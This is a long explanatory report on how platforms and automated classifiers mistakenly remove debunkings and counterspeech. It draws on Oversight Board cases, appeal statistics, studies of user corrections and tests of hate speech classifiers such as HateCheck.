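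TikTok has started to use language models to extract misinformation claims from videos, so that moderators can assess the claims more quickly. This may create a further difficulty, because a video asserting that vaccines contain microchips and a video debunking that assertion may yield the same claim. The moderator would have to go back to the video to find out whether the speaker agrees with it.

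### A newspaper's report on the Taliban

The Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) is the most detailed record of an exemption failing. In January 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced that schools and colleges for girls and women would reopen in March. They did not reopen, but the newspaper had only reported, accurately, what the spokesman said.

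Meta treats the Taliban as a terrorist organisation and banned praise of it, but allowed people to report on it. A Facebook user clicked "report post" on a post but didn't finish the complaint. That click alone triggered a classifier, which judged that the post might break the rule and sent it to an Urdu-speaking human reviewer, who removed it as praise. Meta also imposed strikes on the page and its administrator, who couldn't create public posts for three days and lost other features, such as live video, for longer.

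The administrator appealed the next day, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer also found that the post broke the rule. Meta's software then placed the post in a queue for catching wrongful removals, called High Impact False Positive Override (HIPO), but nobody reviewed it there. Meta restored the post on 25 February, after the Board selected the case.

Human review is a common remedy for automated mistakes, but after an automated system started this process, two reviewers each made the wrong decision about a short text in a language they spoke. Meta couldn't explain why, because it doesn't require reviewers to record their reasons.

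The reviewers' instructions probably explain their decisions. Meta's internal guidance defined praise very broadly, as anything that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, and news that the Taliban would let girls go to school might well do that. The guidance did not define "reporting on", so reviewers had to interpret that exemption for themselves. The Board said it understood why both reviewers had applied the ban instead.

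Meta also preferred its reviewers not to infer what a user meant, to reduce bias and inconsistency, which is a sensible aim when thousands of people apply the same rule. But the newspaper had written an ordinary news report, without saying that it was one or that it disapproved of the Taliban. The Board pointed out that impartial journalists may avoid the overt condemnation that reviewers look for. Under Meta's default, a news post could lose its protection just for being written neutrally.

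The HIPO queue failed for a different reason. Meta ranks posts in it by topic sensitivity, likelihood of a mistake, expected views and the identity of the account. The newspaper's post had about 300 views, which probably lowered its ranking, but the Board thought that a news outlet's post about a matter of public interest should have ranked high enough for review. In mid-2022, Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers on the queue, all with other work too, for a language with about 230 million speakers.

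Meta had already recognised that its rule could get in the way of news. According to internal documents that journalists obtained, it let users post the Taliban's public statements for about a week in late August and early September 2021 without reporting on, condemning or neutrally discussing them. Most users would not have known when this exception began or ended.

The Board asked Meta to narrow its definition of praise, measure how accurately reviewers apply the reporting exemption, and put more people on the HIPO queue. Meta agreed in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet* to make clear to reviewers that reporting may include positive statements about a banned group.

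However, similar mistakes continued. The Oversight Board's *Cartoon Showing Taliban Oppression Against Women* concerns a drawing that a Dutch cartoonist posted in August 2023. It showed Taliban men lowering a car crusher onto a group of women, beside a dial labelled "oppress-o-meter". Meta removed it under the same policy, even though it obviously condemned the Taliban's treatment of women, and restored it after the Board intervened.

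### When a mention is a cover

Platforms have good reason not to exempt every post that looks like reporting or debunking. Someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory could upload an entire lecture about it under the title "Is this man right?" and claim to be just asking a question. Others could present the lecture as news, or add a sentence at the end advising viewers to make up their own minds. Google wrote in its misinformation policy that the exemption "is not an excuse to promote misinformation".

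A commenter on Techdirt's article described a subtler trick, in which someone posts misinformation and deliberately debunks it badly. Such a video would contain both the claim and a critic who calls it false, much like the one in YouTube's microchip example. A moderator would have to judge whether the rebuttal was sincere, or at least competent, which few people could do quickly for an unfamiliar subject.

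Propaganda can also take the form of news reporting. In the Taliban case, the Oversight Board accepted that terrorist groups may spread propaganda through proxies that pose as independent media. If Meta exempted everything written as a news report, these groups would write their propaganda that way.

These are reasons to look closely at posts that claim an exemption, but they don't justify requiring an explicit disclaimer. The requirement tends to miss propagandists who have read the rules, since they can easily add "I condemn this", and to catch impartial reporters, who won't add it, and ordinary users, who may not know that the platform expects it. It may also deter people whose posts would have qualified for the exemption. The Board mentions reports that opponents of the Taliban avoided naming it on Facebook because they feared penalties.

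None of these examples includes data on how often people abuse exemptions, so it is hard to say how strict a platform should be. That also depends on the penalty. When TikTok is unsure about a video, it can leave it up but stop recommending it. This harms a sincere debunker less than removal and a strike would, and it still limits the reach of someone who only pretends to debunk a false claim in order to spread it.

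### False claims that stayed up

A platform can remove some debunkings and still be bad at removing misinformation. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and the Spanish foundation Maldita.es tested how TikTok and YouTube handle misinformation in 2026 by reporting more than 300 French- and Spanish-language videos about climate change. According to Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, an AI model flagged 331 TikTok videos and 894 YouTube videos as likely to break the platforms' rules. Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed ones and confirmed 87 on TikTok and 82 on YouTube. They later added 87 more TikTok videos and 81 more YouTube videos from accounts that had broken the rules before.

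YouTube did not reply to any of the reports. It prohibits running advertisements on climate misinformation but not posting it, so the researchers reported only videos that were earning money. After 72 hours, fewer than 5% showed signs of having lost that income, though some may have lost it later.

TikTok bans climate misinformation, but it restricted only a small minority of the reported videos. In the cases the researchers could trace, it used its rule on conspiracy theories to recommend the videos less, rather than removing them under its climate rule. It left up other videos that made almost identical claims. The researchers appealed 147 times, and TikTok never changed its decision.

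The sample consisted of popular videos and repeat offenders, so it can't give a false negative rate for climate misinformation in general. TikTok's moderators may also have disagreed with some of the fact-checkers' judgements. But people had reported these videos to TikTok under a rule it had published, so missing them is harder to excuse than missing a video nobody had reported.

The trade-off between false positives and false negatives doesn't explain why TikTok removed Full Fact's advice and left these videos up. Its software may give more weight to a video's subject than to its claims, and so rate videos about war as riskier than videos about weather. That would produce both kinds of mistake, but this explanation is speculative because the two cases involve different rules and countries.

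### Appeals in the European Union

Users in the European Union have legal rights that might have helped in these cases. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes a post must give its reasons and disclose whether it used automated means. Scientist Mel and Full Fact would have had a right to the information they never received. After a removal, the user has at least six months to appeal to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the appeal, and the platform may not leave it to software alone. People who report a post can also appeal if the platform leaves it up.

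Users who lose can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the Act. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), it accepts disputes about posts that a platform has removed in the past six months and about posts that it has left up. Its rulings are not binding, though Courthouse News reported that platforms often follow them. The process can also be slow. In Science Feedback's test, the Spanish dispute body answered only about 10% of Maldita.es's complaints within a month, and a rumour may have finished spreading by then.

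The European Media Freedom Act gives news organisations a chance to object before a platform removes their content. Since August 2025, the largest platforms have had to let an outlet declare itself a media organisation if it is editorially independent and answers to a regulator or a recognised system of self-regulation. Before suspending such an outlet's content or reducing its visibility for breaking the platform's own rules, the platform must explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply, or less in a crisis. The platform can still restrict the content afterwards.

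This safeguard would suit a newspaper like the one in the Taliban case, if it were based in the EU, but would do less for a scientist who streams from home or a parent who posts a correction. The Act also exempts measures platforms take against "systemic risks" under the Digital Services Act. Platforms often treat disinformation as such a risk, so they could argue that the safeguard doesn't apply to many of the removals that matter here. YouTube's own exemption works differently. *A look at how we treat educational, documentary, scientific, and artistic content* says that YouTube enforces its policies consistently regardless of who is speaking.

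TikTok publishes the most informative figures on appeals. These cover videos posted in the EU from July to December 2025.

| Rule | Appeals | Reversals | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 62,111 | 45,307 | 72.9% |
| Elections and civic processes | 5,888 | 4,637 | 78.8% |
| Edited and AI-generated media | 37,409 | 32,783 | 87.6% |

The 72.9% covers only removals that users appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so it isn't the error rate for all misinformation removals. TikTok removed 218,163 videos under its misinformation policy in those six months. If the appeals concerned the same videos, it reversed about 21% of the removals. The true error rate could be higher, since most users didn't appeal and some of them presumably had a good case. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 56.5% in Romania to 89.7% in Latvia.

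TikTok says specialised human moderators decide these appeals so that they can consider context. They evidently often disagree with the original decision. They are much less receptive to people who want a video taken down, judging by the 147 failed appeals in Science Feedback's test, although that sample was small and far from random.

Other figures are harder to use. Meta did not report how many posts it removed for harmful misinformation in the same period, citing technical limitations. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 and overturned the platform's decision in 70% of 1,400 cases. However, those cases concerned alleged hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre's first report showed that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it ruled on, but TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s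 First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the user sometimes won because the platform hadn't sent the centre the post.

TikTok doesn't break its reversals down by kind of post, so they could include thousands of debunkings or very few. A table of misinformation appeals wouldn't include every debunking that TikTok removes either. Full Fact's video would be missing even if the charity were based in the EU, because TikTok had classified the video as violence.

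## What corrections by ordinary users achieve

Researchers have counted the corrections people post and tested whether these change anyone's mind. The results give indirect evidence of what is lost when a platform removes a debunking by mistake, which appeal figures don't show. Much of this evidence comes from Twitter during the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers could still download millions of tweets.

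### How many corrections people post

Micallef, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of the Crowd in Countering Misinformation*, counted tweets about fake cures, such as garlic and ginger, and about the rumour that 5G caused COVID-19. They took 89 claims that fact-checkers had found false and searched for tweets from January to May 2020 that mentioned both the virus and a word from those claims, such as "5G" or "garlic". After dropping retweets and non-English tweets, they had 155,468. Two of the researchers labelled 4,800 tweets by hand as misinformation, refutation or irrelevant, and the team trained a classifier on these to sort the rest.

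| Kind of tweet | 5G | Fake cures |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 24,606 | 8,631 |
| Refutations by ordinary users | 26,229 | 8,184 |
| Refutations by fact-checkers | 272 | 169 |
| Irrelevant | 46,176 | 41,201 |

The published totals are 33,237 false claims and 33,413 refutations by ordinary users. (The second total looks like a slip, since the two subjects add up to 34,413, but the two sides are close either way.)

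The search worked much like a word rule, so the table also shows roughly what would happen if a platform flagged every tweet containing those words. On 5G, only about a quarter of the flagged tweets would have made a false claim, and slightly more would have refuted one. Twitter's coronavirus labels, which appeared on jokes about scuba diving that June, probably appeared on many refutations too.

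The near-equal counts don't show that the two sides were equal. In tests, 24% of the tweets that the classifier labelled as misinformation about 5G were something else, as were 30% of those about cures, so a gap of a few hundred tweets isn't meaningful. The researchers had trained it on equal numbers of each kind, which may have biased its labels towards an even split. Claims about garlic and phone masts are also easy to refute. One refutation needed no research and just asks how people can "seriously believe" that the government is killing them with 5G.

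*Angry but Accurate* (Choi and Ferrara, 2026) covered many more subjects and found that tweets supporting false claims far outnumbered tweets opposing them. The study took 15,374 false claims about COVID-19 and retrieved, for each, the 100 tweets from 2020 and 2021 whose wording matched it most closely. A model trained to judge whether one text supports or contradicts another classified 195,922 tweets as supporting a false claim and 68,815 as opposing one, a ratio of nearly three to one. Searching by wording may favour tweets that simply state the claim, so the true ratio could be lower. Even at three to one, software that flagged both kinds of tweet would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

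Micallef and colleagues report that ordinary users, rather than fact-checkers, wrote 96% of these corrections, though their own counts imply a share closer to 99%. Two-thirds of the ordinary users' refutations contained no link, and only 4% of those with links pointed to a fact-checking site. A platform that protected only recognised news outlets and fact-checkers, or only posts that cite a fact-check, would leave nearly all corrections unprotected.

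### Who corrects whom

Most false tweets never receive a correction. In *This is Fake News*, Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues (2023) studied replies and quote tweets, which are reposts with a comment added. They paid crowdworkers to label 10,000 responses to false tweets about COVID-19, then trained a classifier on the labels. Of 10,190 tweets that earlier studies had confirmed as false, users had debunked about 15% in a reply and 12% in a quote tweet. For 333,470 tweets that linked to disreputable websites, the figures were 3% and 1%.

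Corrections were also slow. The median debunking reply came 5.7 hours after the false tweet, compared with 3.6 hours for other replies. Because corrections are scarce, removing one by mistake does more harm. If a false tweet has attracted a single correction and the platform removes that correction, everyone who arrives later sees the claim unanswered.

Frequent debunkers were highly partisan. When the researchers mapped who followed whom among the most active, about 50% fell into a conservative cluster and 41% into a liberal one, with few connections between the two. The study counted insults as debunking and treated every tweet linking to a disreputable site as false, although such sites also publish true stories. Some "debunkers" may therefore have been attacking accurate tweets from the other party. Mistaken corrections can also do harm. In experiments in Britain, Italy and Germany, people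 trusted a true news post less when comments called it false.

*Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2023) examines which false tweets attract corrections. The researchers collected nearly two million replies to 268,990 tweets that their software had classified as vaccine misinformation, such as the claim that the COVID-19 vaccine alters DNA. A second classifier labeled 690,047 of the replies, or 35%, as countering the tweet. Their broad definition of countering includes "the COVID-19 vaccine does not change DNA", but also "you are born to lie" and a request for a reference.

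Among tweets with similar numbers of replies, the heavily countered ones contained about twice as many angry words as the lightly countered ones, and 29% fewer health-related terms. Users whose earlier tweets suggested less education were also more likely to attract corrections. People seem more willing to correct someone who rants than someone who sounds like a doctor, so they may leave the more plausible misinformation alone.

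The heavily countered tweets also had fewer retweets relative to their replies. The corrections may have reduced the spread, as Ma and colleagues suggest, but a tweet that most readers dislike would attract more criticism and fewer retweets even if the criticism had no effect.

Correctors are often angry. On a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, debunking responses in the study by Miyazaki and colleagues had a median score of 0.41, compared with 0.12 for other responses. Choi and Ferrara found more sadness, anger and disgust in tweets opposing false claims than in tweets supporting them, though the differences were small. If you picked one tweet from each side at random, the opposing one would score higher for sadness about 56% of the time. Choi and Ferrara warn that a platform that treats negative emotion as a sign of misinformation may suppress corrections. An abuse filter could also suppress corrections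 without assessing the false claim, much as TikTok's rule on violence caught Full Fact's advice about war rumours.

### How the corrected people respond

*Corrective or Backfire* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies how people respond to corrections. Of about 255,000 replies that countered vaccine misinformation, only 34,765 got an answer. The researchers used GPT-4 to sort the 55,549 answers to those replies. About 43% sided with the false claim, 37% sided with the correction and 20% did neither.

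A correction was labeled a "backfire" if it drew replies defending the claim and none accepting the correction. But such replies don't show that anyone's belief grew stronger. A person who insists that Bill Gates wants to kill people probably thought so before the correction, and someone who changes their mind without replying isn't counted.

The corrections that won agreement were about 5% more polite on average than those that "backfired", and more of them linked to a reliable source. Politeness may not have caused the agreement, since polite people may argue with more reasonable strangers. Martel, Mosleh and Rand (2021), in *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe*, found that the style of a correction had minimal effect.

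A field experiment on Twitter gives firmer evidence that corrections can backfire. *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (2021), by Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, studied what happened when 2,000 users who had shared false political news were corrected by another user. MIT News quotes one of the researchers as saying that corrected users went on to retweet news that was "significantly lower in quality and higher in partisan slant". Their retweets also contained more toxic language, but the tweets they wrote themselves did not change.

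Community Notes, a system on X (formerly Twitter), makes corrections more prominent. Users write notes on misleading posts, and X displays a note once contributors who usually disagree have rated it helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a correction. They compared accounts whose posts received a visible note with accounts whose posts had a proposed note that X never displayed.

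After a first correction, the number of original posts fell by 0.1% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval: -2.7% to 2.6%). The researchers found no significant overall change in misleading posts either. Among the quarter of accounts that had been posting the most misleading material, output rose by about 10%. However, earlier studies that Chuai and colleagues review found that visible notes substantially reduce reposting of the corrected post and make its author more likely to delete it. A correction can therefore limit the damage from one post even if its author's later posting doesn't improve.

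### Whether onlookers change their minds

When a platform removes a correction, people who would have read the exchange without joining in also miss it. These readers usually outnumber the people arguing, and they may have less pride at stake.

Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, tested such corrections on 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Each person saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. A control group saw no comments. A second group saw short comments debunking four of the false posts, and a third saw the same kind of comments with a link to a fact-check. Participants rated how accurate each claim was and how likely they were to share the post, both on four-point scales.

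The comments lowered these ratings by between 0.01 and 0.17 points. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and only the comments with links in India had a clear effect. British participants had little room to improve, because even without a correction they rated the false claims below "not very accurate" on average. Across the three countries, the links added no significant benefit. The comments also had no detectable effect on belief in uncorrected posts, whether true or false.

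These comments were very short, and participants couldn't open the links. Longer corrections may do more, but researchers have argued over how much. A 2023 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded that attempts to debunk misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, replied that this conclusion came from pooling two different effects.

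To illustrate the dispute, suppose people rate their belief in a myth at 2 out of 10 before hearing it, 6 afterward and 4 after a correction. The correction lowered belief by 2 points but left it 2 points higher than at the start. Chan and Albarracin counted the drop as positive and the remaining rise as negative, and averaged such results across experiments. In this example the average is zero, even though the correction undid half of the increase in belief.

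Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the pooled measure as a test of whether corrections eliminate a false belief rather than just weaken it. They also report the effect of corrections alone, d = 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Here d is the difference between two groups' average beliefs divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. An effect of 0.39 means that the average person who saw a correction believes the myth less strongly than about 65% of the people who didn't see one do.

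That second figure is the relevant one for moderation, because a platform that removes a debunking leaves intact a belief that the debunking would have weakened. The figure may be somewhat too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections failed, and many experiments use fuller corrections than a stranger's comment on Facebook. Still, the best estimate is that corrections help a little. The loss from a mistaken removal is small for one reader, but a popular post can have hundreds of thousands of readers.

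Removing a correction may also discourage future ones, because someone who has received a strike for contradicting a stranger is presumably less likely to do it again. People are already reluctant to correct others, according to a book by Leticia Bode and Emily Vraga, as described by the Social Science Research Council. Bode and Vraga argue that platforms will sometimes need to promote corrections and protect the people who make them.

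### The fear that repeating a myth spreads it

Some people would see little harm in removing debunkings, because a debunking repeats the myth. People tend to find familiar claims more believable. If they later remember the claim but forget that somebody refuted it, the debunking will have made the myth more believable. Psychologists call it the familiarity backfire effect when this repetition leaves people believing a myth more than they did before the correction, or more than people who never encountered the myth.

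This is a much stronger claim than saying that corrections work imperfectly. If it were true, a platform could reasonably remove even a sincere and accurate debunking, and software that ignored stance would do less harm than it seems to.

The idea that repeating a myth in order to correct it can strengthen belief in it became popular on little evidence. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* identifies only one clear demonstration, in an unpublished manuscript by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz. They gave people a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, the readers misremembered a substantial proportion of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine had become more negative. Guides for teachers, journalists and science communicators nevertheless advised them to avoid repeating myths as far as possible.

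A 2017 study by Pluviano and colleagues also found that a list of vaccine myths and facts increased false beliefs. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated that study and added a harsher test, which labelled the myths false without giving the facts. They questioned people immediately and again a week later. The myths-and-facts format reduced false beliefs, and neither format increased them at either time.

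In *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) tested whether a debunking could harm people who had never heard the myth. They showed people a correction without the original claim, and the correction did not backfire immediately or after a week. A third experiment found some sign of a backfire among people who had reason to distrust the correction, but only on one of two measures. This possible backfire deserves more study but is weak support for removing debunkings.

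Participants in the experiments were asked to read the corrections, which limits how well the results apply to social media. Someone scrolling past a two-hour video may notice the myth in its title and never reach the rebuttal. This is a good reason to put the rebuttal where people will see it. Removing the whole video would also take the rebuttal away from people who would have watched it.

In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments comparing corrections that put the myth first with ones that put the fact first, among other formats. The order generally made little difference. Detail seems to matter more, since corrections in Chan and Albarracin's meta-analysis worked better when they explained in detail than when they simply denied the claim. A sensible debunking therefore names the myth, says clearly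 that it is false and explains what is true.

The older advice not to repeat a myth when correcting it would at least have helped people avoid automated moderation, since a keyword filter may miss a post that never states the myth.

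## Tests of hate speech classifiers on counterspeech

People who object to hate speech often have to repeat it, just as debunkers repeat myths. Researchers have written tests for these objections, so much of the evidence on whether classifiers can tell use from mention comes from research on hate speech rather than misinformation. Such tests are easier to write for hate speech because people can usually tell whether a short sentence is hateful just by reading it, whereas to judge a post about vaccines and DNA, they also have to know whether the claim is false.

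### Quoted insults on Wikipedia

In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) trained several classifiers to find toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages and hate speech on Twitter. They combined the classifiers into one system and read a sample of its mistakes. So many of the false positives quoted or referred to somebody else's toxic language that the researchers created a category for them. One was a Wikipedia editor's report, "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment." Such cases made up 17% of the false positives they examined from Wikipedia and 8% of those from Twitter, though the Twitter figure represents only four or five tweets.

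Some of the mistakes were in the labels. Annotators had marked as toxic a comment telling a Wikipedia editor that "there is never a reason to refer to another editor as 'an idiot'". The system let it through, which seems right, but this was scored as an error. Van Aken and colleagues disputed the labels on 23% of the Wikipedia comments that the system had supposedly missed, often because the comment only quoted an insult.

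A classifier trained on labels like these learns to treat quoting an insult as an offence, and if researchers then test it on data labelled the same way, the test counts this error as correct.

### How HateCheck works

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test posts for *HateCheck* to try to avoid this problem. They borrowed functional tests from software engineering, where a tester checks one ability of a program at a time using inputs with known correct outputs. Each of the 29 tests is a set of short posts that share one correct label. Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and the other eleven contain acceptable posts that closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from "I hate immigrants" by one word.

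To decide what to test, the researchers interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that "people will be quoting someone, calling that person out" and the system would flag it. Two of the tests therefore cover counterspeech. The 173 posts in the first denounce hate by quoting it, as in "Statements like 'X are scum' are deeply hurtful", where X is a group such as Muslims or disabled people. The 141 posts in the second refer to the hate without quoting it, as in "You have to stop calling X disgusting."

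Five trained annotators checked each post. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the post and others built from the same template. This left 3,728 posts.

They ran these through four systems in December 2020 and January 2021. Two were versions of BERT, a language model that researchers commonly adapted for classification at the time. One version was trained on 24,783 labelled tweets, the same collection that van Aken and colleagues used, and the other on a different collection of 99,996. The other two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows how many posts each system flagged as hateful.

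| Kind of post | BERT (smaller collection) | BERT (larger collection) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising statements ("X are scum") | 91.4% | 80.7% | 98.6% | 10.0% |
| Denouncements that quote hate | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| Denouncements that refer to hate | 70.9% | 70.2% | 81.6% | 20.6% |
| Negated hate ("No X deserves to die") | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |

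Only the first row contains hate, so every flag in the other three is a false positive. Perspective was the most accurate system overall, but it correctly classified only 15.6% of the denouncements that quoted hate and 18.4% of those that referred to it. The two BERT models got between 27% and 33% right.

SiftNinja scored much higher, with about 80% right on both tests, but only because it flagged few posts of any kind. It caught only 9% of the hateful posts in HateCheck, about half the rate at which it flagged posts denouncing hate. Slurs in some of the quotations may explain this, since it reacted more strongly to slurs than to other hate.

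All four systems did about as well on posts that quoted hate speech as on posts that only referred to it, so they don't seem to have treated quotation marks as a sign that the words were someone else's.

The two BERT models had the same design, so differences between them must come mainly from their training data. The model trained on the larger dataset classified 59% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of X" correctly, and the other classified 21% correctly. Both did about equally badly on counterspeech. Perhaps neither dataset contained many objections to hate, or annotators had labelled them inconsistently. Röttger and colleagues suggested adding more counterspeech to the training data.

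These results are from an earlier generation of systems. The test's posts average about nine words and appear without the surrounding conversation. Passing the test shows only that a system lacks one particular weakness. The test is still useful because it's easy to repeat on new systems, and *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) includes both counterspeech tests in each of its ten languages.

### What carries over to misinformation

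Debunkings have a similar structure to these denouncements. "Posts saying 'the vaccine alters your DNA' are wrong" puts a banned statement inside a sentence that rejects it, and "No vaccine alters your DNA" has the same form as "No X deserves to die". A classifier that ignores the rejecting words in denouncements of hate speech will probably ignore them in debunkings too.

However, the remedy is harder to transfer to misinformation. Someone who calls a hateful remark hurtful is almost certainly objecting to hate, so a classifier can learn to treat such words as a sign that a post is acceptable. It can't do the same with words that reject a factual claim. "It's a lie that the covid vaccine alters your DNA" is a debunking, whereas "It's a lie that covid vaccines have been tested" is misinformation phrased as a debunking. To tell them apart, a system needs information about which of the two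 claims is false, which it can't get from analyzing quotation and negation.

The error rates don't apply to misinformation either. Slurs trigger many hate speech classifiers but rarely appear in debunkings about vaccines, so hate speech tests could overstate the error rate for misinformation. They could also understate it, because they leave out posts whose correct label depends on facts.

### Five commercial services in 2024

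Many websites send each comment to a commercial moderation service, which returns scores for categories such as hate or insults. The website decides what score is high enough to act on. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five such services between March and August 2024, using about five million queries.

The posts came from four datasets. Civil Comments contains longer comments, averaging 48 words, and HateXplain contains short posts with explicit hate. The Social Bias Inference Corpus focuses on stereotypes that posts imply. ToxiGen also contains implicit hate, much of it written by a language model. The researchers balanced the datasets between hateful and acceptable posts.

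To find out why the services made mistakes, two of the researchers read a random 5% of the errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain, including 928 false positives, and assigned each error to a category. The categories included counterspeech and descriptive posts. Descriptive posts discuss hateful events or ideas without endorsing them, so they are closer to news reports than counterspeech is.

| Service | False positive rate, ToxiGen | False positive rate, HateXplain | Counterspeech, share of false positives read | Descriptive posts, share of false positives read |
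|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.2% | 44.2% | 9% | 16% |
| Google Natural Language | 39.1% | 76.8% | 9% | 35% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 16.4% | 61.2% | 7% | 9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 41.1% | 6% | 12% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 42.3% | 9% | 16% |

The counterspeech column shows what share of the wrongly flagged posts were counterspeech. It is not an error rate, because it doesn't measure how much counterspeech the services let through. A 9% share of the false positives would mean that a service treated counterspeech unusually badly if counterspeech made up 2% of the acceptable posts, but better than other posts if it made up 15%. Nobody had labelled all the counterspeech in the datasets, so the audit can't show whether the services treated it better or worse than other posts.

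The share is 9% of mistakes for both Google and Perspective, but Google wrongly flagged far more posts on both datasets, so its 9% probably represents many more people. Perspective had a low rate of wrongly flagged posts on ToxiGen, but it also missed 75.4% of the hateful posts there.

The audit reports results by target group for all posts together, but not for counterspeech separately. Google flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 posts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were acceptable. Its false positive rate for posts about Jewish or disabled people reached 99%. In a test that mixed ToxiGen posts about LGBTQ people with other posts, Microsoft's scores separated hateful posts from acceptable ones no better than chance, while OpenAI's did much better. The services tended to flag too many acceptable posts about Black, LGBTQ, Jewish and Muslim people, and to miss more of the hate directed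 at disabled, Asian and Latino people.

Some of these mistakes may come from the threshold the researchers set for flagging. A website could choose a higher one, which would leave some counterspeech unflagged, but also some hate speech.

### Tracing flags to identity words

Hartmann and colleagues suspected that the services were reacting to the names of groups, so they swapped one name for another and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. The five services gave "Being Christian is fun" an average hate score of 0.36 out of 1 and gave "Being Muslim is fun" 0.42. Terms for gay people caused the largest increases, scoring 0.24 higher on average than the corresponding terms for straight people. Words for Latino people, however, usually scored slightly lower than words for white people.

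A second method, called SHAP, estimates how much each word in a post contributes to its score. It hides words in various combinations, sends each version to the service and compares the results. Suppose a service gives a score of 0.9 to "Calling gay people disgusting is cruel". These invented scores show what happens when someone hides "gay", "disgusting" or both:

| Words left visible | Score |
|---|---|
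| Neither | 0.1 |
| "gay" only | 0.5 |
| "disgusting" only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Revealing "gay" adds 0.4 to the score if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes after "disgusting", so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "disgusting", calculated the same way, is 0.35. The two add up to 0.8, the full difference between the first score and the last. With more words, the method averages over every possible order of revealing them, or estimates that average, because the number of orders grows very quickly. The researchers needed more than a million queries even though they applied the method only to posts that the services had misclassified.

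For OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, the five words that contributed most were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google, 26 of the top 50 groups of similar words named an identity. This suggests that classifiers flag counterspeech because people who defend a group usually have to name it and often repeat the insult, and both raise the score. Words like "is cruel" may not lower the score enough to compensate.

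The services probably learned this from their training data. Hartmann and colleagues found that annotators had labelled as hate speech 85% of the sentences in HateXplain that contained neutral words for minorities. For words referring to Muslims, the figure was 97%. A classifier trained on such data could do well by flagging every sentence that mentions Muslims. The companies disclose little about their training data, so this explanation remains a guess.

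The researchers used SHAP only on mistakes, so their analysis can't show how often the same words helped a service classify text correctly. SHAP also identifies which words raised a score, but doesn't explain why the service associated them with hate.

### Models, labels or missing context

The classifiers mislabeled most of the counterspeech in HateCheck, and missing context can't explain these failures. A sentence such as "Statements like 'X are scum' are deeply hurtful" contains everything a reader needs to label it, and annotators who saw only the text agreed almost perfectly on the labels.

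That leaves the models and their training, which are hard to separate from outside, though the evidence points more towards training. Yadav and Bhardwaj showed with slurs in Hinglish that a small classifier can learn from suitable examples not to flag condemnation, although their sentences were short and tidy. *Understanding Self-Narration of Personally Experienced Racism on Reddit* (Yang and Counts, 2018) trained classifiers to recognise posts in which people described their own experiences of racism, and reached 83% accuracy, so these posts evidently differ from racist ones in ways that software can detect. A model whose only labels are "toxic" and "not toxic" may never learn the difference if annotators apply those labels carelessly.

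Better models don't necessarily fix this. The Annenberg School for Communication reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model than BERT, treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences. This may reflect caution rather than a misreading of the sentences, since a platform could reasonably want to remove slurs whatever the writer meant. Platforms have less reason to remove the words "vaccine alters your DNA" regardless of the writer's meaning.

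*People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, published in *PNAS* in 2024, examined real posts from a neighbourhood social network. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including large language models, disproportionately flagged posts in which users described being targets of racism. Human users also disproportionately flagged these posts. Such posts aren't always counterspeech, but they have to mention the abuse to report it.

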